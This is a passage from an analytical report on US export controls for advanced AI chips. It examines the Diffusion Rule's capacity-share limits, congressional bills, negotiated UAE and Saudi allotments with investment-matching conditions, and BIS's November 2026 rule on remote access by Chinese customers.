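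A start-up building its first data centre in Malaysia would have had all its capacity in one middle-group country, so it could not have met the conditions of universal status until it owned more than 13 times as much capacity elsewhere. Patel and colleagues' analysis, written two days after the rule came out, has a heading that includes the phrases "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" and "Western Hyperscale Strength". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies.

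However, the shares applied only to companies with universal status, so the start-up could have avoided them. It could have applied for ordinary licences and put everything it owned in Malaysia, as long as Malaysia's quota had room. It could also have sought national status there, which came with a fixed ceiling but no obligation to keep anything at home.

National status could also have suited quite large companies. Its ceiling would have reached 320,000 H100s per country in 2027, which is more than 7% of a company's capacity unless the company owns over about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. The American company with 2 million would have had more room in a single country under national status from the second quarter of 2026, when the ceiling would have risen to 170,000. With national status in five countries, it could eventually have held 1.6 million H100s abroad without being subject to the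 50% limit.

This route would have meant more paperwork and uncertainty for the company, which would have needed a separate approval for each country and had to give BIS a customer list that universal validated end users did not have to supply. Holding both kinds of status would not have given a company the advantages of both, because the shares applied to all the covered chips that a universal validated end user owned, whichever approval they came in under. BIS was in effect relying on the convenience of universal status to get companies to accept the shares. That convenience may not have mattered much to a company that planned to build in one or two middle-group countries.

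### Shares and quotas as capacity grows

A national quota is fixed, here at 790 million TPP, while a 7% share grows with the company. The two are equal when T is about 11.3 billion TPP, or 713,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to the size of Anthropic's campus in Indiana. A company that owned more than one such campus could have put more chips in a middle-group country than the quota allowed all of that country's unvalidated buyers together over three years.

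| Company's total (H100-equivalents) | Minimum in the US, if American | Maximum outside partner countries | Maximum in one such country | Compared with the national quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,400 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 7,000 | 14% |
| 713,000 | 357,000 | 178,000 | 49,900 | Equal |
| 2 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 140,000 | 2.8 times |
| 5 million | 2.5 million | 1.25 million | 350,000 | 7 times |

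If a company with 713,000 H100-equivalents doubled its capacity every year, its limit in one country would rise from about 50,000 to 400,000 in three years, while the national quota would stay at 50,000. A limit set as a share of the company's capacity doesn't need to be revised when chips get faster, because the company's capacity in the country and its total capacity both rise. This avoids the problem that forced the Clinton administration to keep raising its supercomputer limits.

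This works only if the company upgrades evenly. If it keeps its old chips in the United States and sends the new ones abroad, it reaches its limits sooner. An American company with a million H100s at home could install about 263,000 B300s abroad before 50% of its computing power was there.

The shares also do not cap a country's total, because each approved company has its own 7% allowance. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 10.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all five had held universal status and chosen the same country, they could have installed about 750,000 there, 15 times the national quota. At the Indiana campus's ratio of power to computing, these chips would need about 1,200 megawatts, roughly two thirds of the AI-ready data centre capacity that CSIS expected Malaysia to have in 2027.

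A firm-level location obligation can keep most of a group of companies' compute in the United States and allied countries, however much they have in total, which is much closer to the goal Jake Sullivan gave for the rule. It cannot keep the amount of compute in any particular host country small. The amount Malaysia could receive, for example, would rise or fall with how much American companies built at home, regardless of anything Malaysia did.

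### When building at home falls behind

Data centres often open late. Suppose the American company with 2 million H100-equivalents, already at its limits, plans to grow to 3 million by adding 500,000 in the United States, 250,000 in allied countries and 250,000 in middle-group countries, which would keep every share the same. If the American site had to wait a year for its power connection while the foreign sites opened on time, the company would have 2.5 million H100-equivalents, with 40% in the United States and 30% outside the partner countries. Both shares would break the rule. To comply, the company would have to leave all the new foreign sites empty until the American site opened.

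Companies could have protected themselves by staying well below the limits. A company with 1.4 million of its 2 million H100-equivalents in the United States could have added 800,000 abroad before 50% of its compute was abroad, even if it built nothing more at home.

The wording also seems to allow a cheaper solution. T is the computing power of the chips a company owns, and paragraph 6 does not require that they be switched on. If the delayed company had already taken delivery of its 500,000 American chips, it could have left them in a warehouse in the United States and counted them in full. Chips stored abroad would also have counted towards the limits, which cover chips a company transfers to a foreign location as well as those it installs there. Storage would have been expensive, since chips lose value quickly, but a company with a finished data centre standing idle abroad might have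 thought it worthwhile to stay within the 50% limit this way, even though the stored chips would have done no computing.

A company's shares can also change when it does nothing abroad. If it scraps 200,000 old H100s in Virginia, T falls and its foreign share rises. The regulation forbids it to "transfer or install" more than the permitted share, and the company has done neither. It is unclear whether BIS would have called this a breach of the 25% and 7% limits, but it probably would have for the 50% limit, which it planned to measure on fixed dates. A company could not have corrected its shares immediately, because it had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under its universal status.

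### How close companies already were

The big cloud companies do not publish their AI capacity by country, so outsiders cannot check any one of them against the three limits. Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough test of the whole industry. Excluding China, about 80% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and 20% to other countries.

A company with that distribution would easily meet the 50% limit. It would meet the 25% limit even if none of its foreign chips were in allied countries, and many are. The American share is also rising. The two broad limits would therefore have required little change from the average company. They would mainly have prevented a later move abroad, for example to countries with cheap power or generous subsidies.

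Individual companies can differ from the average, and the 7% limit could have constrained one whose other shares were unremarkable. A company with 85% of its chips in the United States and 10% in Malaysia would be well within the 25% and 50% limits but over the 7% limit in Malaysia. Patel and colleagues also mention "Oracle Tears" and "Malaysia's Stranded Capacity" in their heading. At the start, the 7% limit probably mattered more than the others, at least for companies with a large campus in a single middle-group country.

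### The GAIN AI Act and "trusted United States persons"

Members of Congress have since proposed a similar obligation with only one of the three limits. The *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced with five Senate colleagues from both parties, mainly concerns chip sales to China and other "countries of concern". Anyone seeking a licence for such a sale would first have to offer the chips to American buyers and give them at least 15 business days to respond.

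Another part of the bill would let a "trusted United States person", in practice an approved American company, send advanced chips to any other country without a licence. The company would have to keep ownership and control of the chips once they were in operation. To qualify, the company could not "transfer or install a majority" of its total processing performance outside the United States. The bill gives no percentage, but this amounts to the Diffusion Rule's 50% limit.

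The bill has no equivalent of the 25% and 7% limits. An American company with 2 million H100-equivalents could put a million of them in the United Arab Emirates, seven times as many as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. The bill also excludes allied companies, which could have obtained universal status under that rule. Entities based in countries of concern could own no more than 10% of a trusted company, and the company would have to favour chips from factories that help revive American manufacturing. The bill does not specify whether a company's total includes the chips of its parents and subsidiaries. The Commerce Department would presumably decide that in its regulations, which it would have 90 days to write.

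The Senate text may also contain a drafting error. It lifts the licence requirements in sections 742.4 and 744.23 of the export regulations, but the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement for advanced chips was in section 742.6. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 5885*, the House version refers to 742.6 instead. Both versions have the same majority test and 10% ownership limit.

Neither bill has advanced. PolicySoup's *S. 3150 (119th)* lists the Senate bill as still in the Banking Committee, and LegisLetter's page from April 2026 lists the House bill as in the Foreign Affairs Committee. A version of the act had a better chance in autumn 2025, when the Senate included it in its annual defence bill. The House did not include it, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*. Nvidia and the chip industry's trade association lobbied against it, and Transformer's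 *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, pressed lawmakers to remove it. Congress left it out of the final law that December. The dispute was mostly about giving American buyers priority over Chinese ones, so the bill's failure is weak evidence of how much support the majority test has.

The test has since reappeared in a bill with better prospects. Banks introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the Senate in April 2026. It would give Congress time to review chip sales to China and would ban sales of the most powerful chips there. It too exempts trusted United States persons. In June, Florida Republican Brian Mast offered the same measure in the House as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) repeats the majority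 test almost word for word, cites section 742.6, and lets a trusted company's subsidiaries hold the chips. It would also require BIS to consider extending the exemption to "certain allied countries", which would bring it closer to universal status.

The exemption would be worth less now than when Banks first proposed it. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it already excludes qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster. Those companies would gain more from the exemption in the Gulf states, where the rule restored earlier licence requirements.

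WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the Senate's defence bill included the act. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip measures for the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by 8 December the House's defence bill also included the act and Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

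On that date it was still unclear whether the exemption had survived. Negotiators seem to have changed other parts of the act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, while the ban in the June amendment had no time limit.

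## Negotiated allotments and investment conditions

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which exporters would have had to start complying with on 15 May. On 15 May, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. The US government then negotiated with the largest Gulf buyers one country at a time over how many chips each could have, who would run them and what the country would invest in the United States in return. The Diffusion Rule had left a little room for negotiation, since a government could double its quota by giving assurances, but BIS had fixed the higher figure in advance.

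### The UAE's half a million chips a year

The campus is part of an agreement between the US government and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building it, and American companies will help run it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers".

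The chip numbers come from press reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025 (Malay Mail, 2025). The agreement would last through 2027 and perhaps until 2030, according to Evertiq's summary of the same reporting, *US to allow UAE to import millions of Nvidia's AI chips* (2025). G42 would get 20% of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and American companies would probably share the rest.

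This is a national quota negotiated by the two governments, with a smaller quota inside it for one local company. If all the chips were B300s, a year's allotment would come to 30 billion TPP, the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s. That is 38 times the 790 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the UAE's unvalidated buyers over three years. G42's share alone would be equivalent to about 380,000 H100s a year, whereas under the rule it could have held no more than 320,000 in total by 2027 as a national validated end user. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a Bloomberg story, put G42's purchases over the life of the deal at the equivalent of between 1 million and 1.5 million H100s. Three years of G42's share in B300s would fall near the lower end of that range.

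The American companies' share would also have been hard to fit within the Diffusion Rule's firm-level limits. By Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, 400,000 B300s are equivalent to about a million H100s. That one-year amount exceeds the roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents in total that the five big American owners of AI compute could have placed in one country under the 7% limit.

The reported limit is set in chips rather than TPP, so it allows more computing power with each generation. Tom's Hardware expects the allotment to cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips first, then Rubin and Feynman (*U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*). If a new chip were twice as fast as the B300, the same allotment would provide twice the computing power without further negotiation.

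### From licences to a list of names

SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* called the UAE deal a "guaranteed import quota", but the country still needed licences, which came slowly.

| Date | Who could receive chips | Quantity | In H100s, by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | About 19,000 |
| October 2025 | American operators in the UAE | Reports differ | Unknown |
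| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | About 133,000 |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies | No ceiling in the rule | No ceiling |

Microsoft described its licences in terms of Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip, although it planned to ship GB300s, according to The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025). An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, and by that measure the licences covered only about 5,000 GB300s.

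The value of the October licences is harder to establish. TechInformed reports several billion dollars' worth of chips and Tom's Hardware tens of billions, although both cite Bloomberg. At Patel and colleagues' estimated price for GB300s, $3 billion would buy 39,000 chips and $30 billion would buy 390,000. Both reports say that G42 got none. The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025) adds that it was unclear when BIS would issue more licences. In response, G42 told Semafor (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*) that it had "gold-standard" measures to keep chips from reaching China.

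On 19 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* could mean 35,000 for the two companies combined, but Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports 35,000 each. For G42, 35,000 chips is about a third of its reported allotment for one year.

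In July 2026, BIS replaced quantities with a list of named organisations. Its final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), let listed organisations receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence and set no numerical limit. The American companies on the list are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that sales to everyone else in the UAE still needed a licence. So did sales to listed companies for certain prohibited uses. The 500,000 figure may survive as an understanding between the two governments, but it does not appear in the rule.

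The permission for G42 and Core42 was due to expire on 6 April 2027. BIS wrote that they would need to reapply if they had not become "U.S. companies" by then, but it did not define what would qualify them as such.

### What has been built

Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that by 8 December 2026, G42's data centre company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts. The buildings were entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports the same milestone. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* had promised 500 megawatts in 2026. It also says the UAE's ambassador confirmed the first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips in May 2026, a year after the agreement.

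The finished buildings account for 4% of the planned 5 gigawatts. They belong to Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). The same story reports that officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country because of the war with Iran.

If they needed as much power per unit of computing as Anthropic's Indiana campus, 500,000 GB300s would require about 2 gigawatts, ten times what these buildings will provide. Newer chips do more work per watt, so they may need less, but the UAE clearly could not have installed a full year's allotment at its campus by the end of 2026. G42's 35,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts at the same ratio, which the first buildings could supply. So far, construction and licensing have limited the campus more than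 the reported ceiling has.

### Where the Saudi terms differ

Saudi Arabia's deal gives a larger public role to one company, Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns. SemiAnalysis values the whole agreement, which covers much more than AI, at $600 billion. The clearest official chip figure is Humain's licence for 35,000 GB300s, the same number as G42's. The July 2026 rule applied only to the UAE, so Humain did not get G42's temporary exemption from licensing.

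Humain has also been choosing its customers on commercial grounds. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. That is about 60%, compared with the 80% of chips that the UAE agreement reportedly set aside for American companies. By August 2026, Humain was serving customers with a system of AMD chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

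Humain's planned data center capacity could reach several gigawatts, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), but the company needs money to build it. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reports that Humain is seeking billions in outside capital and may struggle to secure customers. A larger chip allotment would not solve either problem.

### A dollar in the United States for each dollar at home

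The UAE also agreed to match its AI spending at home with AI spending in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes this as a condition of recent licences, with the UAE spending one dollar on American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spends on its own. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* that the UAE had reaffirmed a commitment to "matching investments", but did not give the ratio.

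If H is what the buyer spends on AI infrastructure at home and U is what it invests in the United States, a one-for-one condition requires

U ≥ H, or equivalently H ≤ 0.5 × (H + U)

This is a siting obligation on the buyer. It uses the same 50% share as the Diffusion Rule's limit on American companies, but it is looser because it counts dollars instead of computing power. A foreign fund could presumably meet a matching condition by buying part of a data centre that other investors would have financed anyway, which would not increase the number of chips in the United States.

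BIS has not explained publicly which investments count or how soon the money must arrive. It is unclear whether the UAE must match what Oracle or Microsoft spends there. If it must match only G42's spending, and G42 has a fifth of the chips, the obligation is perhaps a fifth as large.

If the UAE itself paid the full $30 billion for Stargate UAE, a one-for-one investment condition would raise its total outlay to $60 billion. The second $30 billion would buy an asset that can earn income and be sold later, so the cost of the condition is what the investor loses by holding that asset instead of its next best investment. Tom's Hardware confuses outlay with price when it concludes that similar terms would make chips "2X more expensive" for buyers elsewhere.

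If the American investment earns a return of q a year, the money could have earned r elsewhere, and the investor holds it for n years, the cost as a share of the amount invested is

cost = 1 − ((1 + q) / (1 + r))ⁿ

The table applies this to $30 billion held for ten years by an investor who could earn 8% elsewhere at similar risk.

| Annual return in the United States | Value after ten years | Cost in today's money |
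|---|---|---|
| 8% | $64.8 billion | None |
| 5% | $48.9 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 0% | $30 billion | $16.1 billion |
| Total loss | Nothing | $30 billion |

The investment condition doubles the price of a project at home only if the investor loses the whole investment. If the investment returns 5%, the condition works like a surcharge of about 25% on the project, and above 8% the investor comes out ahead. The condition would cost a buyer almost nothing if it had already planned to put the money into American data centres.

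That describes the UAE better than most countries. BIS values its existing direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, and the UAE has pledged another $1.4 trillion over ten years. Even if all 5 gigawatts of the campus cost as much per gigawatt as Stargate UAE, the total would be $150 billion, so a full match would use only about a tenth of the pledge. A company that has to borrow, by contrast, must find twice the capital before it can open its first data centre, even if the American half eventually pays for itself. A matching condition therefore favours countries with large sovereign funds, whether or not they are the safest places for chips.

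### The draft rule of February 2026

In early 2026, the Commerce Department considered applying a version of the Gulf terms to the whole world. On 26 February it sent other agencies a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to review, and on 13 March it withdrew the draft, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The department never published the text, so press accounts are the only source for its terms, and they disagree on some important points.

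According to Tom's Hardware, orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a faster approval process. That is equivalent to about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the Diffusion Rule's annual limit for small orders, although orders within that limit had needed no approval. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the lowest tier as a limited exemption. For larger orders, the buyer would have needed clearance from the Commerce Department before the seller could apply for a licence, and might have had to disclose its business activities and accept inspections. Some accounts also mention a tier for up to 100,000 chips, with assurances from the buyer's government, but Tom's Hardware and Fudan University do not list it.

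Reports differ most on the top tier, for 200,000 chips or more. Freifeld, citing a document seen by Reuters, reports that the plan considered requiring security guarantees or investment in American data centres. Tom's Hardware and Fudan University report that buyers would have needed both. The difference matters to countries such as Japan and Britain, which could easily give security guarantees but might refuse to pay for data centres in America. The draft reportedly covered every country, including such allies.

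Tom's Hardware reports that the threshold applied to chips operated by one entity in one country. The draft would therefore have set no national quota, and five companies with 150,000 chips each could all have stayed below the top tier. Costs would also have jumped at the threshold. Patel and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GB300s would cost about $15 billion. If the investment condition were one-for-one and applied to the whole order, the last chip would trigger an obligation to invest $15 billion. Fudan University gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with capacity from 200,000 GB300s. Nscale could have avoided the threshold by dividing the chips among several countries, if BIS allowed that.

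In a statement on 5 March, the Commerce Department presented the draft as an extension of its work in the Gulf, citing its "historic Middle East agreements" and internal discussions about "formalizing that approach". It also rejected comparisons with the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". But people familiar with the draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome too, and a White House official told Axios that it did not reflect the president's position. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, said the draft could help control the spread of chips but objected that a worldwide licence requirement looked like a way to gain leverage over allies.

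The department gave no reason for withdrawing the draft. A former official told Reuters that the administration was probably divided. An administration official described the discussions as preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

Three days later, the department opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales. Groups of companies led by American industry could submit proposals for 90 days from 1 April 2026, according to Fudan University. A "pre-set" consortium had to offer everything from chips and data centre storage to models, security and applications, while an "on-demand" consortium could form around one foreign project and supply only what it needed. The Secretary of Commerce selects the consortia after consulting other departments. The program gives government backing to particular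 sellers and packages, but it does not fix how many chips a country may buy or where a buyer must invest.

### Flexibility, leverage and political favour

Bargaining avoids the Diffusion Rule's uniform ceiling because negotiators can consider each country's power supply, security and ties to China, and adjust its allotment as circumstances change. They can also release chips in stages. In the UAE, BIS licensed American operators first, approved G42 with conditions a month later, and removed G42's licence requirement the following July.

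Negotiating allotments also lets the United States trade access to chips for security commitments. G42 removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and by February 2026 it was building a system to let American officials check who used its clusters, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. A uniform quota would have given G42 less reason to accept such terms, although the Diffusion Rule's national validated status came with similar conditions. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the approach "compute diplomacy" and sees the November 2025 approvals as a precedent for further cooperation on AI.

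A government can use its leverage over chip exports for purposes that have little to do with chips. When BIS eased its controls in July 2026, it cited the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described the change as a reward. A country with equally secure data centres that took no part in the war had no similar way to earn better terms. The July rule also moved decisions closer to the president. The Secretary of Commerce decides which companies to add to the UAE list after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which would have helped review applicants under the Diffusion Rule, have no stated role.

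Critics suspect that private interests also influenced the terms. The Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report, points out that investors linked to the UAE bought almost half of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before the 2025 inauguration. In July 2026, BIS promised to "favorably review" chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. At a congressional hearing in February, Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, rejected the suggestion of a favour, arguing that the administration wanted to export chips anyway. TNW notes that there has been no finding of misconduct.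 But the governments negotiated in private and there are no published criteria for how many chips a country should get, so outsiders have no standard for judging whether the UAE received special treatment.

Companies also have to plan around permissions that can change quickly. A large data centre takes years to build and longer to pay for itself, while G42's licence-free access was to last less than nine months. TNW argues that each of the company's concessions has secured only temporary permission. Bloomberg, as summarised by TNW, reported that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies so that it can keep buying chips after April 2027. After such a sale, the data centres would stay in Abu Dhabi with the same chips and possibly the same customers.

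## Licences that depend on a firm's headquarters and customers

G42's executives have considered selling a majority stake because a company's nationality can now decide whether it gets chips. The November 2026 rule applies the same principle more widely. BIS considers who will receive advanced chips in five countries with a high risk of diversion, and who will use such chips through data centres anywhere abroad. As an interim final rule, it has bound companies since 19 November, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

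BIS issued the rule during a public dispute within the administration. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In its announcement, BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The text uses "SI", for super intelligence, throughout, where earlier rules used "AI". An executive order changed the term, but it refers to the same chips.

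### Why companies could rent chips they could not buy

Until November, a Chinese AI developer could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that nobody could sell to it without a licence. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, a view it reaffirmed in 2014. A company exports something when it ships hardware or transfers software or technology abroad. A customer who sends data to a remote machine and gets back results receives neither the machine nor its code.

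Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the chips were going to another country. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its new worldwide licensing section. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

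Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, an exporter needed a licence to supply a Beijing company's subsidiary in Malaysia, just as it would to supply the parent. Bona fide operators of existing data centres could continue to use and service their chips "until further notice".

In the summer of 2026, a supplier needed a licence to sell even one H100 to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia, but that company could rent 50,000 H100s from a Malaysian company without a licence.

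On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that many people saw a gap in BIS's legal authority. BIS has now acted without the bill. It still controls the movement of chips, but it has made the need for a licence depend on whom the data centre will serve. Wiley's analysis concludes that this considerably narrows the old exemption for cloud services but doesn't end it.

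### The requirement for five countries

The first licence requirement depends on destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" for all five.

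Chips for American companies are exempt as long as the exporter files reports with BIS. A company qualifies if either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, whereas the Diffusion Rule's exception for partner countries required both. Under the wording of BIS's summary, a Malaysian group might be able to buy chips through a subsidiary headquartered in California. BIS would probably examine such an arrangement closely, and a Chinese group could not use it, because the separate requirement for Chinese-owned companies would still apply.

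The exemption is also ambiguous when one company owns the chips and another uses them. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", so an American cloud company that puts its own chips in a rented Malaysian building should qualify. It is less clear whether a Malaysian company could buy chips without a licence if it planned to rent all of them to an American company.

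Companies from other allied countries get no such treatment. A Japanese company that wants to equip a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, needs a licence, just as a Malaysian company does. The Diffusion Rule would have let the Japanese company apply for universal validated status on nearly the same terms as an American rival.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. The Diffusion Rule had instead offered governments a larger quota in return for cooperation.

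### The requirement for data centres with Chinese customers

The second requirement applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to a company from an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Significant means more than 12 million TPP, which is equivalent to 200 B300s or about 760 H100s. BIS reviews applications case by case.

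American-owned data centres are not exempt from the licence requirement. If Microsoft rented a Beijing AI developer 1,000 B300s in a data centre in Malaysia or Germany, suppliers would need a licence to send more chips to that data centre.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect owners from the countries concerned. The licence requirement also covers indirect access, so a Malaysian data centre cannot avoid it by renting to a Singaporean cloud company that then rents the same capacity to a customer in Beijing.

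The licence requirement depends on the data centre, not on what each chip will be used for. Suppose a site already rents 1,000 B300s to a Chinese developer and orders 500 more for a Malaysian bank. The rule's wording seems to require a licence for those 500 too, because they will be "used in" a data centre that serves a Chinese company above the threshold. This gives operators a reason to keep their Chinese customers in separate buildings, and Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider doing so.

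Spreading chips across separate buildings may not avoid the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres". These are facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with four linked sites could not offer a Chinese customer 150 B300s at each, since the total would be 600. Four unrelated operators probably could, as long as their sites worked separately. The case would be harder if the customer rented from all four and used its own software to divide requests among them.

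The control also applies after chips are delivered. Export regulations treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item never moves. If a data centre in Thailand starts out with Thai customers, its owner or operator must get a licence before giving a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP, even if that owner or operator was not a party to the original sale. The usual *de minimis* allowance, which frees many foreign-made products from US control if they contain only a little controlled American content, does not apply. A server that a Taiwanese company assembles around covered American chips is therefore still subject to the requirement.

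### What the threshold measures

TPP is a peak rate, so the threshold apparently depends on how much capacity a customer can use at once, not on its total use over a year. A Chinese company could rent 200 B300s continuously for a year without crossing the threshold, but would cross it by renting 400 for a week.

There is some doubt about whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster write of access for "companies" and treat the total as an aggregate. If ten Chinese customers each rent 100 B300s at one site, each has half the permitted amount, but together they have five times the permitted amount. A cautious operator would add them up. Morrison Foerster consider the threshold and the method of aggregation key subjects for companies to address in their comments to BIS.

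The threshold is far below what training a leading model requires. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the Diffusion Rule's initial frontier threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But BIS wants to limit "training or running" advanced models, and 760 H100s can run one for a useful number of customers. A low limit also makes it harder for a developer to assemble a large cluster by renting it in small pieces.

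Chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts a user sees, are exempt from this second requirement because BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. A Chinese shopping company could therefore rent 10,000 B300s in Johor to recommend products. The same chips could train a language model overnight, so the exemption depends on how the customer uses them, which the operator may find difficult to check. The exemption also does not remove the destination requirement. If a Malaysian company owned the Johor site, its suppliers would still need a licence because the chips were going to Malaysia.

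The rule seems not to cover computing inside the United States, because moving chips from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is not an export and BIS describes the rule as covering "overseas data centers". It closes only most of the rental loophole abroad, although McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes it as closing the loophole. Chinese companies can still rent small amounts of computing abroad, run recommender systems or apparently rent from American sites. The Remote Access Security Act could reach those sites because it would let BIS regulate the access itself.

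### The deadline for existing services

Many data centres already had Chinese customers above the threshold when BIS published the rule. To continue those services, they must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so operators depend on BIS to decide in time. Comments close four weeks before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to change the terms first.

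The penalty is unusual because BIS threatens the future hardware supply of operators without a licence, rather than simply ordering them to disconnect their customers. That may reflect the limits of its authority, since an operator that just continues a service neither ships a chip nor changes its use. The threat would be serious for a company that planned to expand or needed replacement parts, but less so for one that already had all the chips it wanted, at least until BIS put it on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

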